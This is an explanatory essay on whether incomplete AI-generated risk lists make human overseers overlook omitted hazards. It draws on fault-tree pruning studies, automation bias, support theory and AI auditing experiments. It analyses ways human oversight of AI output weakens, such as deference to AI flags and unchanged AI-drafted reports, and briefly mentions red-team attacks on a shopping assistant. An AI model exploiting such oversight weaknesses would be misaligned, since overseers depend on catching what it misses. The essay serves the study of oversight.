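# Do AI-generated risk lists make human overseers overlook what the lists leave out?

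## What would it mean for a risk list to blind its reader?

A risk list itemises the ways a system could go wrong. Engineers have long written such lists by hand before putting a machine, a medical procedure or a piece of software into service. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write them too. Their lists cover hazards of a design, threats to a computer network, criticisms of another model's answer, or the findings of a red-team exercise, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A human overseer then reads the list and decides whether the system is acceptable. Few lists include every failure mode, meaning every specific way the system can go wrong, and the concern is that reading an incomplete list makes the overseer worse at noticing what it omits.

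A real example of an AI-generated risk list comes from radiotherapy. The Radiation Planning Assistant, a web platform from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, automatically produces a radiation treatment plan from a patient's CT scan and an approved order. Hospitals examine such software with failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team goes through the process step by step, lists what could fail at each step, and scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The team then multiplies the scores to rank the failures by priority. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had physicists, quality engineers and software developers prompt four language models for failure modes of the platform. The models produced 190 candidates. The team discarded 44 as meaningless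 or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, and kept 79 that earlier expert analyses had not contained. The top entry, with a score of 360, was that staff skip their own quality check because they assume the software has already done it.

Suppose a physicist at a clinic about to adopt the platform receives those 79 entries, finds a safeguard for each, and must then say whether the platform is ready. The answer depends partly on failure modes that are not among the 79. Nair and colleagues studied what the models could add, and did not test whether reading the entries made anyone less likely to think of other failure modes. Their order of work also gave some protection against this effect, since human experts had analysed the platform twice before any language model did, and one of those analyses had produced 290 possible failure modes.

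Many teams will start from an AI-written list. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on safety engineering, considers a company that builds humanoid robots for elder care and gives its engineers an AI-written hazard analysis as their starting point. A model trained on general robotics literature might organise the analysis around mechanical failure and collisions. Even if everything in the analysis were correct, it could omit what happens when a resident with dementia, alone at home, does not understand a warning signal. The same problem can arise in research on AI risk. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a language model to generate candidate scenarios of how unsafe actions could lead to losses, and warns that such help can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

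### Coverage and the unknown total

Coverage is the share of a system's real failure modes that a list, a person, or both together have identified. If a system has ten failure modes and the team has identified seven, coverage is 0.7. Perceived coverage is the share that the overseer believes the team has identified. An unlisted item is a real failure mode missing from the list.

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the total number of hazards. Siddique points out that no one can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis is complete, because some failure modes are discovered only through accidents. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, contrasts a fabricated citation, which a lawyer can look up, with a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. Nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Similarly,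 an overseer can check every hazard on a list without learning anything about the hazards it omits.

Some formats include an entry for whatever they don't name, though numbered lists usually don't. A fault tree, which is a diagram that sorts the causes of a failure into branches, often ends in a catch-all branch called "all other problems". A fault tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus the catch-all.

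When experimenters don't know the total number of failure modes, they either plant known faults or pool everything the participants found and treat that as the total. Pooling overstates the share each participant found, because it leaves out any failure modes that they all missed.

### Three effects that "over-reliance" runs together

Psychologists call the general danger automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear, instead of searching and judging for oneself. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people act on a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where people fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. An incomplete risk list could lead an overseer to make errors of omission. These errors can arise in several ways,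 and an experiment that shows one of them does not show that the others occur.

One possibility is that the overseer believes the list is more complete than it is. An experimenter can measure this by asking overseers what share of the real failure modes has been identified, then comparing their answers with the true share. A group that saw no list has to answer the same question, because people may overestimate their thoroughness even without a list. If readers of a list estimate 90 percent coverage when the true figure is 70, and people without one estimate 70 percent when it is 50, both groups are 20 points too high, and the list has not made its readers more overconfident.

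In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent, which on some tasks introduced a silent defect, a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed these defects. But every participant worked with the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how confident they would have been in code they had written themselves.

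The overseer may also search less for unlisted items. Someone who knows that the list has gaps can still spend the afternoon verifying its entries. Siddique argues that people tend to favor verification because it is bounded and produces visible progress, while open-ended search may produce nothing. Siddique's estimate that engineers would spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort on verification is an assumption. The number of unlisted items people find is a better measure than how they spend their time. The participants whom Dissanayake and colleagues observed were active enough, but many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect.

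If readers of a list find 80 percent of the listed failure modes and 20 percent of the unlisted ones, the list may not be the cause, because the AI may have omitted the problems that are hard for anyone to think of. Only a control group that examines the same system without a list can show how hard the unlisted problems are to find. Both groups also need the same amount of time. Siddique expects managers who see an AI draft an analysis in minutes to shorten the schedule, from 40 hours to 24 in one illustration, and an experiment that let the hours differ would partly measure the effect of the deadline.

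Finally, the overseer may notice an unlisted item and then drop it because it is not on the list. Siddique attributes this to self-doubt, because the engineer is weighing a hunch against the output of a system that has processed far more safety analyses than any individual. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe two ways this happens among clinicians who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. A reader may decide to recall a patient for further tests, see that the software has marked nothing, and reverse the decision, although the procedure forbids this. Or the reader may wait to see whether the software marks a moderately suspicious feature, and so come to demand stronger evidence for unmarked features than before. In both cases the reader has looked, and Alberdi and colleagues list reduced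 search as a separate mechanism. They also object to explaining all these errors as "complacency", since some occur among people who distrust the software.

To detect dropped findings, the experimenter has to record reviewers' suspicions as they arise, through notes or thinking aloud, and compare them with the final report. With only the report, the experimenter can't tell a finding that someone dropped from one that nobody made. The no-list group is necessary because careful reviewers discard many of their suspicions anyway, often rightly. It would count against the list if reviewers who had it were more likely than the no-list group to discard suspicions about real failure modes that the list omits.

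### The detection ratio

The detection ratio helps estimate how many unlisted items people miss. It is the rate at which people find unlisted items with the list in view, divided by their rate without any list. A ratio of 1 means the list makes no difference to how many unlisted items they find. A ratio below 1 means the list makes them find fewer, and a ratio above 1 means it helps them find more, as could happen if one entry reminds them of a related problem.

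A system might have ten failure modes, six of which appear on an AI-generated list. Without the list, a reviewer might find five of the ten, including two of the four that the list omits. Given the list, the same reviewer might accept all six entries but find only one of the other four.

| | Reviewer alone | AI list alone | Reviewer with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six listed failure modes | 3 | 6 | 6 |
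| The four unlisted items | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The reviewer's rate on unlisted items falls from two in four to one in four, so the detection ratio is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. Total coverage nevertheless rises from five to seven. In general, if the list contains a share *L* of the failure modes, an unaided reviewer finds a share *u* of the rest, and the detection ratio is *d*, then

coverage with the list = *L* + (1 − *L*) × *u* × *d*

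which here gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The list helps overall and still weakens the search for what is missing. With a shorter list and a low enough ratio, the total could fall below what the reviewer finds alone.

The total of seven can also be compared with eight, the combined total if the reviewer had finished working alone before opening the list. And the count gives all failure modes equal weight. If the one the reviewer no longer finds is the one that injures a patient, a gain of two in the total does little to make up for missing it.

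An experiment by Skitka lets us calculate the ratio. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students were told that the aid could miss events and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Of those six, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed 0.18. Detection was about 59 percent with the aid and 97 percent without, a ratio of about 0.61. (Skitka's discussion gives 65 percent for the aided group, which does not match the averages and would put the ratio at 0.67.) Over all 100 events, the aided students still did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

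The students estimated that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. They underestimated its coverage and still missed more of the events it left out. Correcting an overseer's estimate of a list's coverage may therefore do little to improve their search for what the list omits. However, students who felt that the aid made them more accurate, or that it took over responsibility for the monitoring, tended to miss more.

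### Direct evidence and evidence by analogy

Direct evidence comes from people who received AI-written lists of problems and then judged or searched a system. There is little of this evidence, and much of it lacks one of the measurements described above.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring the detection ratio. In the study, 71 students looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant, once unaided and once with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged failures in the transcript and drafted the report. With help, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, and the average number of different strategies per student rose from 2.5 to 3.3. The AI flagged a failure in 275 exchanges, and the students' category for the failure matched the AI's in 264 of them. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.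 They may have been deferring to the AI or agreeing with correct flags. It is unclear which, because they did not record their own judgment before they saw the AI's. The study included a condition without AI but did not measure how often students caught failures that the AI had missed, which the detection ratio requires.

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes an experiment in which eleven teams brainstormed the risks of a companion chatbot. Teams that started from an AI-written list named 21.1 risks on average, while those that started from a list by human practitioners named 15.6. The AI's list may have widened what people considered, or the practitioners' list may have narrowed it. Telling which would require a control group that started without a list, and the experiment had none.

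Studies of AI assistants that converse and act provide less direct evidence. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 security testers eight hours to break into a test network, and gave half of them an AI coding agent. The assisted testers made more valid findings and covered more of the network, although a tester working without AI had the highest individual score. The assisted testers' attack paths also tended to converge, which might mean that they left the same things unexplored. But they had an assistant rather than a fixed list whose gaps could be counted.

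The remaining evidence is by analogy, and it includes the better-controlled experiments. In the fault-tree studies, people judge how much probability belongs under "all other problems" after researchers have removed branches from the diagram. These studies involve no AI, and participants estimate how much is missing without having to find it, so the results are evidence about perceived coverage but provide little about search. Studies of image prompts, such as marks on breast X-rays, do provide evidence about search and dropped findings, as does Skitka's flight simulator. But an unmarked tumour is still on the image and a gauge in the red zone is still on the screen, whereas someone has to think of an unlisted hazard of an elder-care robot. The analogy cannot settle whether this difference makes an incomplete list more harmful than an incomplete set of marks, because nothing visible prompts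 the reader to keep looking, or less harmful, because a written entry can suggest related hazards.

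## Do people notice when branches are cut from a fault tree?

Engineers use fault trees to judge the safety of machines that have too short a record for accident statistics, as nuclear reactors did in the 1970s. They estimate how likely each branch is and combine the estimates. If they leave out an important branch, the machine looks safer than it is. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core because their control cables ran too close together. A fault tree that treated the five systems as independent backups would have had no branch for that fire.

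Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, psychologists at the research group Decision Research, studied whether people notice when branches are missing from a fault tree. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), they tested college students and experienced garage mechanics on a tree for a car that does not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the wording of the task and the main figures.

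### Cutting half the tree

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh, catch-all branch was labeled "All Other Problems". Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

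All of them imagined 100 trips on which a car's failure to start caused a delay of at least a minute, and estimated how many of the delays each branch accounted for. The estimates had to add up to 100. The instructions described the tree as an aid to thinking about the problem and warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't change why cars fail, so readers who allow for what is missing should add the removed branches' full share to the catch-all, "all other problems". Readers of the full tree attributed 39.0 failures in 100 to the starting system, the ignition and mischief together, and 7.8 to the catch-all. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should have put 46.8 (39.0 + 7.8) under the catch-all, but they put 14.0.

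| Failures out of 100 | Full tree | Starting, ignition and mischief cut | Battery, fuel and engine cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| All other problems, if readers had allowed for the cuts | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

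Most of the cut branches' share of failures went to the branches still shown. The estimate for the battery, for example, rose from 26 failures in 100 to 43. Psychologists now use the term "pruning bias" for this failure to move enough probability to the catch-all branch.

The catch-all roughly doubled, but it would have risen even if the students had noticed nothing missing, because the estimates had to total 100 and fewer branches shared that total. If the students had scaled up the four remaining branches in their original proportions, the catch-all would have come to 7.8 / 61.1, or 12.8 in 100, barely below the 14.0 they gave. With the battery, fuel and engine branches gone, the same calculation gives 16.7, and the students put 22.7. In that case they made some allowance for the missing branches, though far too little to reach 61.1.

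The figures also measure perceived coverage, because the share of failures that readers don't assign to the catch-all is the share they think the named branches explain. Readers of the full tree put this at about 92 percent. Readers of the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches put it at 86 percent, but consistency with the full-tree readers' estimates would have required 53 percent. This measure weights each cause by how often it occurs, so it differs a little from a count of failure modes.

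Slovic and colleagues report that in a further study, the researchers obtained the same result and also asked how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. Readers of the pruned trees gave lower estimates than readers of the full tree. These lower estimates may matter more to an overseer than the division among branches, because the overseer has to decide whether the whole system is acceptable, and an incomplete list could make that system look safer.

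### Detail and splitting

The students seem to have thought about the causes they were shown, although filling in numbers carelessly might also produce a result like this one. Those who saw the full tree judged fuel problems to be 73 percent as common as battery problems, and a separate group whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches put the ratio at 72 percent. Careless answers would be unlikely to agree so closely.

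Two other changes to the tree support the same conclusion. Fischhoff and colleagues varied the amount of detail, either throughout the tree or on only some branches, and this had little effect on the estimates. Students who read only a branch's name judged it about as troublesome as students who also read the specific causes beneath it. If students had answered at a glance, they would probably have given more weight to the branches that took up more of the page.

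They also presented the same problems as either one branch or two, for example by splitting the ignition system into an ignition branch and a distribution branch. The students attributed about 30 percent more failures to the two branches combined than to the single branch. So the students could fill in the contents of a heading themselves, but the number of headings still influenced their estimates, and they made little allowance for missing headings.

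The splitting result also casts doubt on the benchmark of 46.8, which comes from students who saw the starting, ignition and mischief branches separately. Separate presentation inflates estimates. If it inflated this total by 30 percent, the catch-all should have held about 36 failures in 100, which is still more than twice what the students who saw the pruned tree gave it. However, merging four branches into one might shrink the total by more than merging two does. The experiment also compares one group's judgments with another's, not with how often cars actually fail for each reason, so it shows that the judgments depend on the diagram but not which diagram gives the most accurate estimates.

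### Mechanics

Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Mechanics who saw the full tree attributed 41 in 100 failures to the battery, compared with 26 for students. They also attributed more failures to the ignition and fewer to the starting system than students did.

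The mechanics put 6.0 of every 100 failures under the catch-all in the full tree. In the pruned tree, that number should have risen to 44.1 to cover the missing branches, but they put only 21.5 there. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive" as laypeople to the missing branches.

That description looks slightly harsh. Had the mechanics ignored the cuts and scaled up the remaining branches, the catch-all would have held 9.7 failures in 100. Their actual answer was about a third of the way from there to the expected 44.1. Students with the same branches missing covered about 4 percent of the corresponding distance. The difference suggests that expertise helped, but with only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, a few unusual answers could have produced much of it. It is more certain that people who repaired cars for a living still left about half of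 the expected share out of the catch-all.

Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, tested the role of knowledge more directly by comparing people who knew more about a fault tree's subject with people who knew less. Those who knew more were more accurate and showed less pruning bias, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches. The mechanics' figures fit this result better than they fit the claim that experts and laypeople are nearly alike.

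Knowledge had a similar effect on consumer judgments. Houghton, Ho and Posavac ran three experiments in which people evaluated something from limited information. People tended to overestimate the importance of the attributes they had, which made their judgments too extreme. Those who knew the domain overweighted these attributes less. An overseer with experience of the system under review would therefore probably misjudge a risk list's coverage less than a newcomer would, but could still misjudge it.

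### Later tests

Readers of a pruned tree might have had a good reason to give the catch-all branch a low estimate. A researcher who shows someone a diagram of why cars fail to start would normally include the main causes, so readers may have trusted the diagram rather than failed to notice what was missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by varying how credible the story behind the tree was. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimation of the catch-all to credibility.

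Russo and Kolzow found that some causes fit more than one branch. If the starting system is missing from the tree, for instance, a reader who thinks of a corroded cable might count it under the battery instead of the catch-all. The estimate for the catch-all is then too low even though the reader remembered the cause. Unclear categories can therefore explain part of the shortfall, though Russo and Kolzow attribute a broader distortion to how easily different causes come to mind.

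In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) studied a catch-all category that professionals use in emergencies. When someone goes missing in the wilderness, search planners divide a map into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each one. They also assign a probability to the "rest of the world", everywhere outside the search area. According to Hill's earlier work, long delays in finding a lost person most often happen because the person has left the search area and the planners extend it too late.

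Hill gave 32 men a map and a fictional case of a deer hunter lost in a forest. The men had helped plan an average of about 26 searches. Each first estimated the probabilities that the hunter was inside and outside the search area. Half then considered five segments inside the area, while the other half considered five routes by which he could have left it. Finally, everyone estimated the two overall probabilities again.

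The average probability for the rest of the world fell from 16 to 14 percent among planners who considered the segments and rose from 19 to 22 percent among those who considered the ways out. The difference between these changes was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had just examined in detail. Planners with long experience were no less likely to do so than the others.

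A few percentage points can still delay a search. Planners update their estimates each time a sweep of the area finds nobody. If the initial probability that the hunter is outside is *r*, and each sweep would find him with probability *p* if he were inside, then after *n* failed sweeps

probability that he is outside = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

Suppose each sweep has an even chance of finding the hunter if he is in the search area. The probability that he is outside the area passes one half after two failed sweeps if it starts at 22 percent, and after three if it starts at 14 percent. Planners who waited for that point before extending the search would therefore extend it one sweep later if they started from 14 percent.

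Hill's experiment is related to the fault-tree studies but does not replicate them. Nobody removed anything from the map, and each planner gave estimates before and after seeing the breakdown. The experiment suggests that itemising what lies inside a boundary can lead people to assign less probability to what lies outside, even when they have been trained to reserve some for it. The effect was modest, which is a reason not to assume that every incomplete list will distort judgment as much as the pruned trees did.

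### From fault trees to AI-written lists

The fault-tree experiments give good reason to expect that people will overestimate how much an incomplete risk list covers. In some ways the experiments made omissions easier to notice, because the subject was familiar, the instructions warned that the categories were probably incomplete, and the tree had a catch-all category, which numbered lists usually lack. A sentence at the top of a risk list saying that it may not be exhaustive would resemble that warning, which the students mostly failed to act on.

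The results on detail suggest that readers are more likely to overlook a missing category of hazard than missing examples within a category that the list names. If a list names a category but gives few examples, readers may be able to supply the rest, as students did when they saw the name of a branch without its causes. The hazard analysis in Siddique's elder-care example lacks even a heading that would lead readers to think of a confused resident.

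Splitting one problem into several entries could also mislead readers. Language models can describe the same problem several times in different words, and Nair and colleagues discarded duplicates of this kind. If readers respond to separate entries as the students responded to separate branches, leaving duplicates in a list would make the listed hazards seem a larger part of the total risk. This is a prediction, because no fault-tree experiment tested such lists.

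It is less clear how large the bias would be when an overseer judges an AI system. The students estimated frequencies (a number of failures out of 100), whereas an overseer may judge the probability that something serious is missing. Tversky and Koehler (1994) found in *Support Theory* that people's estimates for the parts of an event tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and that the excess is greater for probabilities than for frequencies. The car experiments might therefore understate the effect on an overseer.

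The experiments also had no group that worked without a tree, so they can't show whether a pruned tree makes people overestimate coverage more than a blank page would.

More importantly, nobody in these experiments had to find a fault, so the results can't be used to estimate the detection ratio. A student who assigned 14 of every 100 failures to the catch-all category might have named the ignition immediately if asked what was missing.

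The trees also came from experimenters, who cut branches that readers of the full tree held responsible for 39 and 53 percent of failures. Overseers may trust an AI's list more or less than a psychologist's diagram, and an AI may omit different things. A model trained on thousands of repair manuals is unlikely to omit the ignition, but may leave out a rare failure that accounts for only one or two percent of the total. An overseer who ignored that failure would be only slightly wrong about the share of failures the list explains, even if the missing failure were fatal.

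## Why does an incomplete list look complete?

A student who put 14 failures in 100 under "all other problems" had surely heard of ignition systems. To correct such estimates, we need to know why that knowledge had so little effect. Reminders should help if readers don't think of the missing causes. If they instead trust whoever drew up the list, a warning about the author should help more, and a chatbot known for its mistakes might mislead people less than a psychologist's diagram.

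### Availability, ambiguity and credibility

According to the availability explanation, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and causes missing from the page come to mind less easily than those printed on it. The rival explanations are ambiguity, where readers count a missing cause under a branch that is still listed, and credibility, where they trust the author to have included the main causes.

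All of these explanations lead to the same low estimate for the catch-all, so the estimates alone can't separate them. Russo and Kolzow therefore observed the steps behind the estimate separately. They looked at which causes people generated for a fault, to see what comes to mind before anyone assigns a probability. They also looked at how people sorted causes into branches, to see how often a cause that belongs in the catch-all ends up elsewhere. Together with the varied cover story, these observations suggested that availability had a broad effect and that ambiguity had an effect wherever categories overlapped, but they did not implicate credibility.

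Ambiguity may matter more for AI-written lists than for a diagram of a car, because hazard lists often have broad headings, such as "misuse" or "human error", that could cover almost anything. An engineer who thinks of a confused resident alone with a care robot might file the thought under "human error" and not add it to the list, even though no entry describes the problem and no safeguard addresses it.

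### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* provides a formula for how descriptions affect probability judgments. In the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description *A* has some support, *s*(*A*), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. If exactly one of *A* and *B* is true, the judged probability of *A* is

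P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Suppose the named branches of a fault tree have a combined support of 60, and the words "all other problems" have a support of 10. The catch-all's share of the total is 10 / (60 + 10), or 14 percent. If someone replaces those words with the specific causes they stand for, and these causes have a combined support of 40, their share is 40 / (60 + 40), or 40 percent. The original branches' share falls from 86 percent to 60 percent, although neither the car nor the support for those branches has changed.

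Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the general rule. If *A* covers two possibilities, *A*₁ and *A*₂, without mentioning either, then

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁ or *A*₂) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂)

The left-hand inequality means that naming the parts of a category tends to raise its support. "Joe will fly to Miami this year" has less support than "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure", because the longer version may bring to mind trips that the reader would otherwise overlook. The right-hand inequality means that judging the parts separately tends to raise their total support further. This fits the car experiments, in which people attributed more failures to a problem when it was split into two branches than when it was presented as one.

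Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list put "none of the above" at 50 percent. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent, and they put gastroenteritis at 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the short-list group.

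Pain in that part of the abdomen is a textbook sign of appendicitis, so the doctors almost certainly knew of the link. They still did better than the readers of the car diagram, because they gave their catch-all category nearly three-quarters of the share it should have had.

Forgetting can't explain everything that Redelmeier and colleagues found. They asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one outcome: death in hospital, death later within the year, survival for one to ten years, or survival beyond ten. The average estimates were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent, which add up to 164 percent rather than 100. Physicians don't need to be reminded that a patient might live or die. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention, because people focus more on a possibility named in the question than on the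 unnamed alternatives. An overseer could similarly remember an unlisted hazard and still give it too little weight.

In another of their experiments, the list affected a decision. Medical students read about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache, and then a sentence saying that many diagnoses were possible. When the sentence gave only sinusitis as an example, 20 percent recommended a brain scan. When it also gave four more serious conditions, 32 percent did. However, the students may have taken the examples as a colleague's advice about what to worry about. If so, the colleague's credibility could account for the difference.

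Redelmeier and colleagues consider this objection for probability judgments in general. They point out that the heart-attack physicians knew that others were judging different outcomes, and that the effect also appeared in non-medical problems where participants knew that chance had selected the question. To check whether people overrate the probability of whatever they are asked about, they had one group of students estimate the probability that the heart-attack patient would survive his hospital stay, and another the probability that he would die. The averages were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to almost exactly 100, as support theory predicts for two alternatives. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which such pairs added up to more than 100 percent in some cases and less in others. The theory therefore predicts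 the direction of the error better than its exact size.

### Why a strong list may make things worse

In the worked example, the catch-all had a support of 10 although its causes had a support of 40 when named, so the reader gave them a quarter of their weight. Brenner and Koehler describe earlier work suggesting that this weight falls as the named possibility becomes stronger:

weight = 1 − *β* × *s*(*A*)

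Here *s*(*A*) is the support for the named possibility and *β* is a positive constant. People tend to ask only whether an explanation might be wrong when it looks strong, but are more likely to go through the alternatives one by one when it looks weak. In one experiment, participants read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. When the evidence implicated every suspect more strongly, the five probabilities added up to even more, although only one suspect could be guilty.

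In the example, a *β* of 0.0125 gives a weight of a quarter. If the named branches had a support of 30 instead of 60, the weight would rise to 0.625 and the catch-all's support to 25. The reader would then give the catch-all 45 percent, fairly close to the 57 percent it would get with its causes named. With the stronger branches, those percentages were 14 and 40. The experiments concerned single suspects and outcomes, not whole lists of hazards. If the pattern holds for lists, readers would make less allowance for gaps in a detailed, well-argued list than in a thin one. Language models are good at producing detailed, well-argued text, regardless of what it leaves out.

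### Equal shares for every entry

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) propose instead that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Each branch would start at about 14 percent in the full car diagram, which had seven branches, and at 25 percent in the pruned diagrams, which had four. The catch-all would start with the same share as any other branch, however many causes it covers.

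Fox and Clemen found in five studies that people's probability estimates leaned toward giving each listed category an equal share. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject better, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities, showed it. Availability, ambiguity and the wish to go along with the experimenter could not fully explain the results.

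More recent evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman used 603 Americans to repeat four studies from 2003. In one of the original studies, some participants estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, a wording that leads people toward one half. Others estimated the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which leads people toward one seventh. Ding and Feldman mostly reproduced the effect of such wording on estimates, though it was smaller than in the original studies. They found no consistent effect on a choice between two rewards. In the original study of that choice, 23 percent took the riskier option under one wording and 11 percent under the other. The way a list divides up the possibilities may therefore affect overseers' beliefs more reliably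 than their decisions.

If overseers did start by giving each item on a list an equal share, a longer list would look more complete. A catch-all added to the 79 hazards that Nair and colleagues kept would start with a share of 1 in 80. In a numbered list without a catch-all, the missing hazards would get no share.

### People overrate their own lists too

An overseer without an AI list has to make one from memory, and people also misjudge how complete their own lists are. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) summarises three years of experiments on this at the University of Oklahoma for the US Navy. In many of them, participants saw some of the courses a student had taken and judged what the student's major might be. The researchers could calculate the right answers from 166,858 enrollment records. When participants compared a few named majors with "all other" majors,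 the overwhelming majority overestimated the probability of the named ones.

One of the team, Mehle, asked mechanics and students who knew something about cars to think aloud about why a car was malfunctioning. The mechanics named an average of 3.36 possible causes per problem and the students 3.43. All participants together named an average of 17.8, and a mathematical model gave an estimate of 21.5 possible causes. An average participant therefore thought of about 19 percent of the pooled causes, or 16 percent of the estimated total. Both totals include improbable causes, so a mechanic who named three likely ones may have covered most of what usually goes wrong.

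The participants' overconfidence is harder to excuse. Mechanics and students both overestimated how likely it was that their own causes included the true one. If all their estimates had been right, the pooled causes would have had a combined probability of 5.04, but no set of causes can have a probability above 1.

Gettys and colleagues then tested whether recall was the problem. They asked some participants to list majors that belonged in the catch-all before judging it, and showed others examples of what it contained. Both groups became less overconfident about the named majors. In a separate experiment, participants wrote down all the plausible majors they could think of, then saw a computer's suggestions and added any they liked. The chance that their set contained the student's real major rose from 48 to 57 percent for student participants and from 51 to 60 percent for professional curriculum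 advisers. Participants must have recognized many of the added majors as plausible after failing to recall them. Even with these additions, their sets fell well short of the best possible score of 89 percent.

Participants who generated their own majors were also significantly more overconfident than those who judged majors the experimenters supplied. Gettys and colleagues suggest that participants who wrote their own lists had used up their ideas and had few left for imagining what was missing. This comparison partly makes up for the lack of one in the car experiments, where every participant had a diagram. It suggests that an overseer could overestimate the coverage of an AI-written list and still be less overconfident than if they had written the list alone. However, the supplied sets were short, and an overseer may react differently to pages of hazards than to three candidate majors.

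An earlier study by the same laboratory suggests when people stop adding to a list. Participants most often thought of new hypotheses when fresh evidence contradicted the ones they had, and they tended to add a new one only if it was plausible enough to compete with the best so far. Gettys and colleagues call this a search for "leading contenders". It is a sensible way to find the most likely explanation of one event but a poor way to review a system for hazards, because several hazards can be real at once and a rare one can be the worst. Little would also prompt an overseer to search further if the list already seemed to account for everything.

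### Can reading some items block others?

Memory research suggests that reading a list may also make the omitted items harder to recall. In 1968 the psychologist Norman Slamecka reported that people who studied a set of words and then received some of them as hints recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who received no hints. Psychologists call this part-list cuing. Other researchers found the same effect with facts that people already knew, such as the names of US states. One explanation is that the hints keep coming back to mind and crowd out the rest. Another is that they disrupt the order in which people would otherwise search their memory.

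Part-list cuing would lower the detection ratio even for an overseer who knew exactly how incomplete the list was. But participants in part-list cuing experiments recall items from a fixed set they have already learned. An overseer also finds hazards by examining the system and reasoning about it, and that reasoning can start from a listed hazard.

Another experiment by Gettys and colleagues comes closer to an overseer's task, because participants had to think of possibilities instead of recalling a set. They tried to identify a place that has unusual smells, is open only in business hours, and is somewhere people spend little time. Participants who first considered a bakery were more likely to go on to suggest a restaurant or a flower shop, while those who first considered a dump were more likely to suggest a chemical plant or a sewage works.

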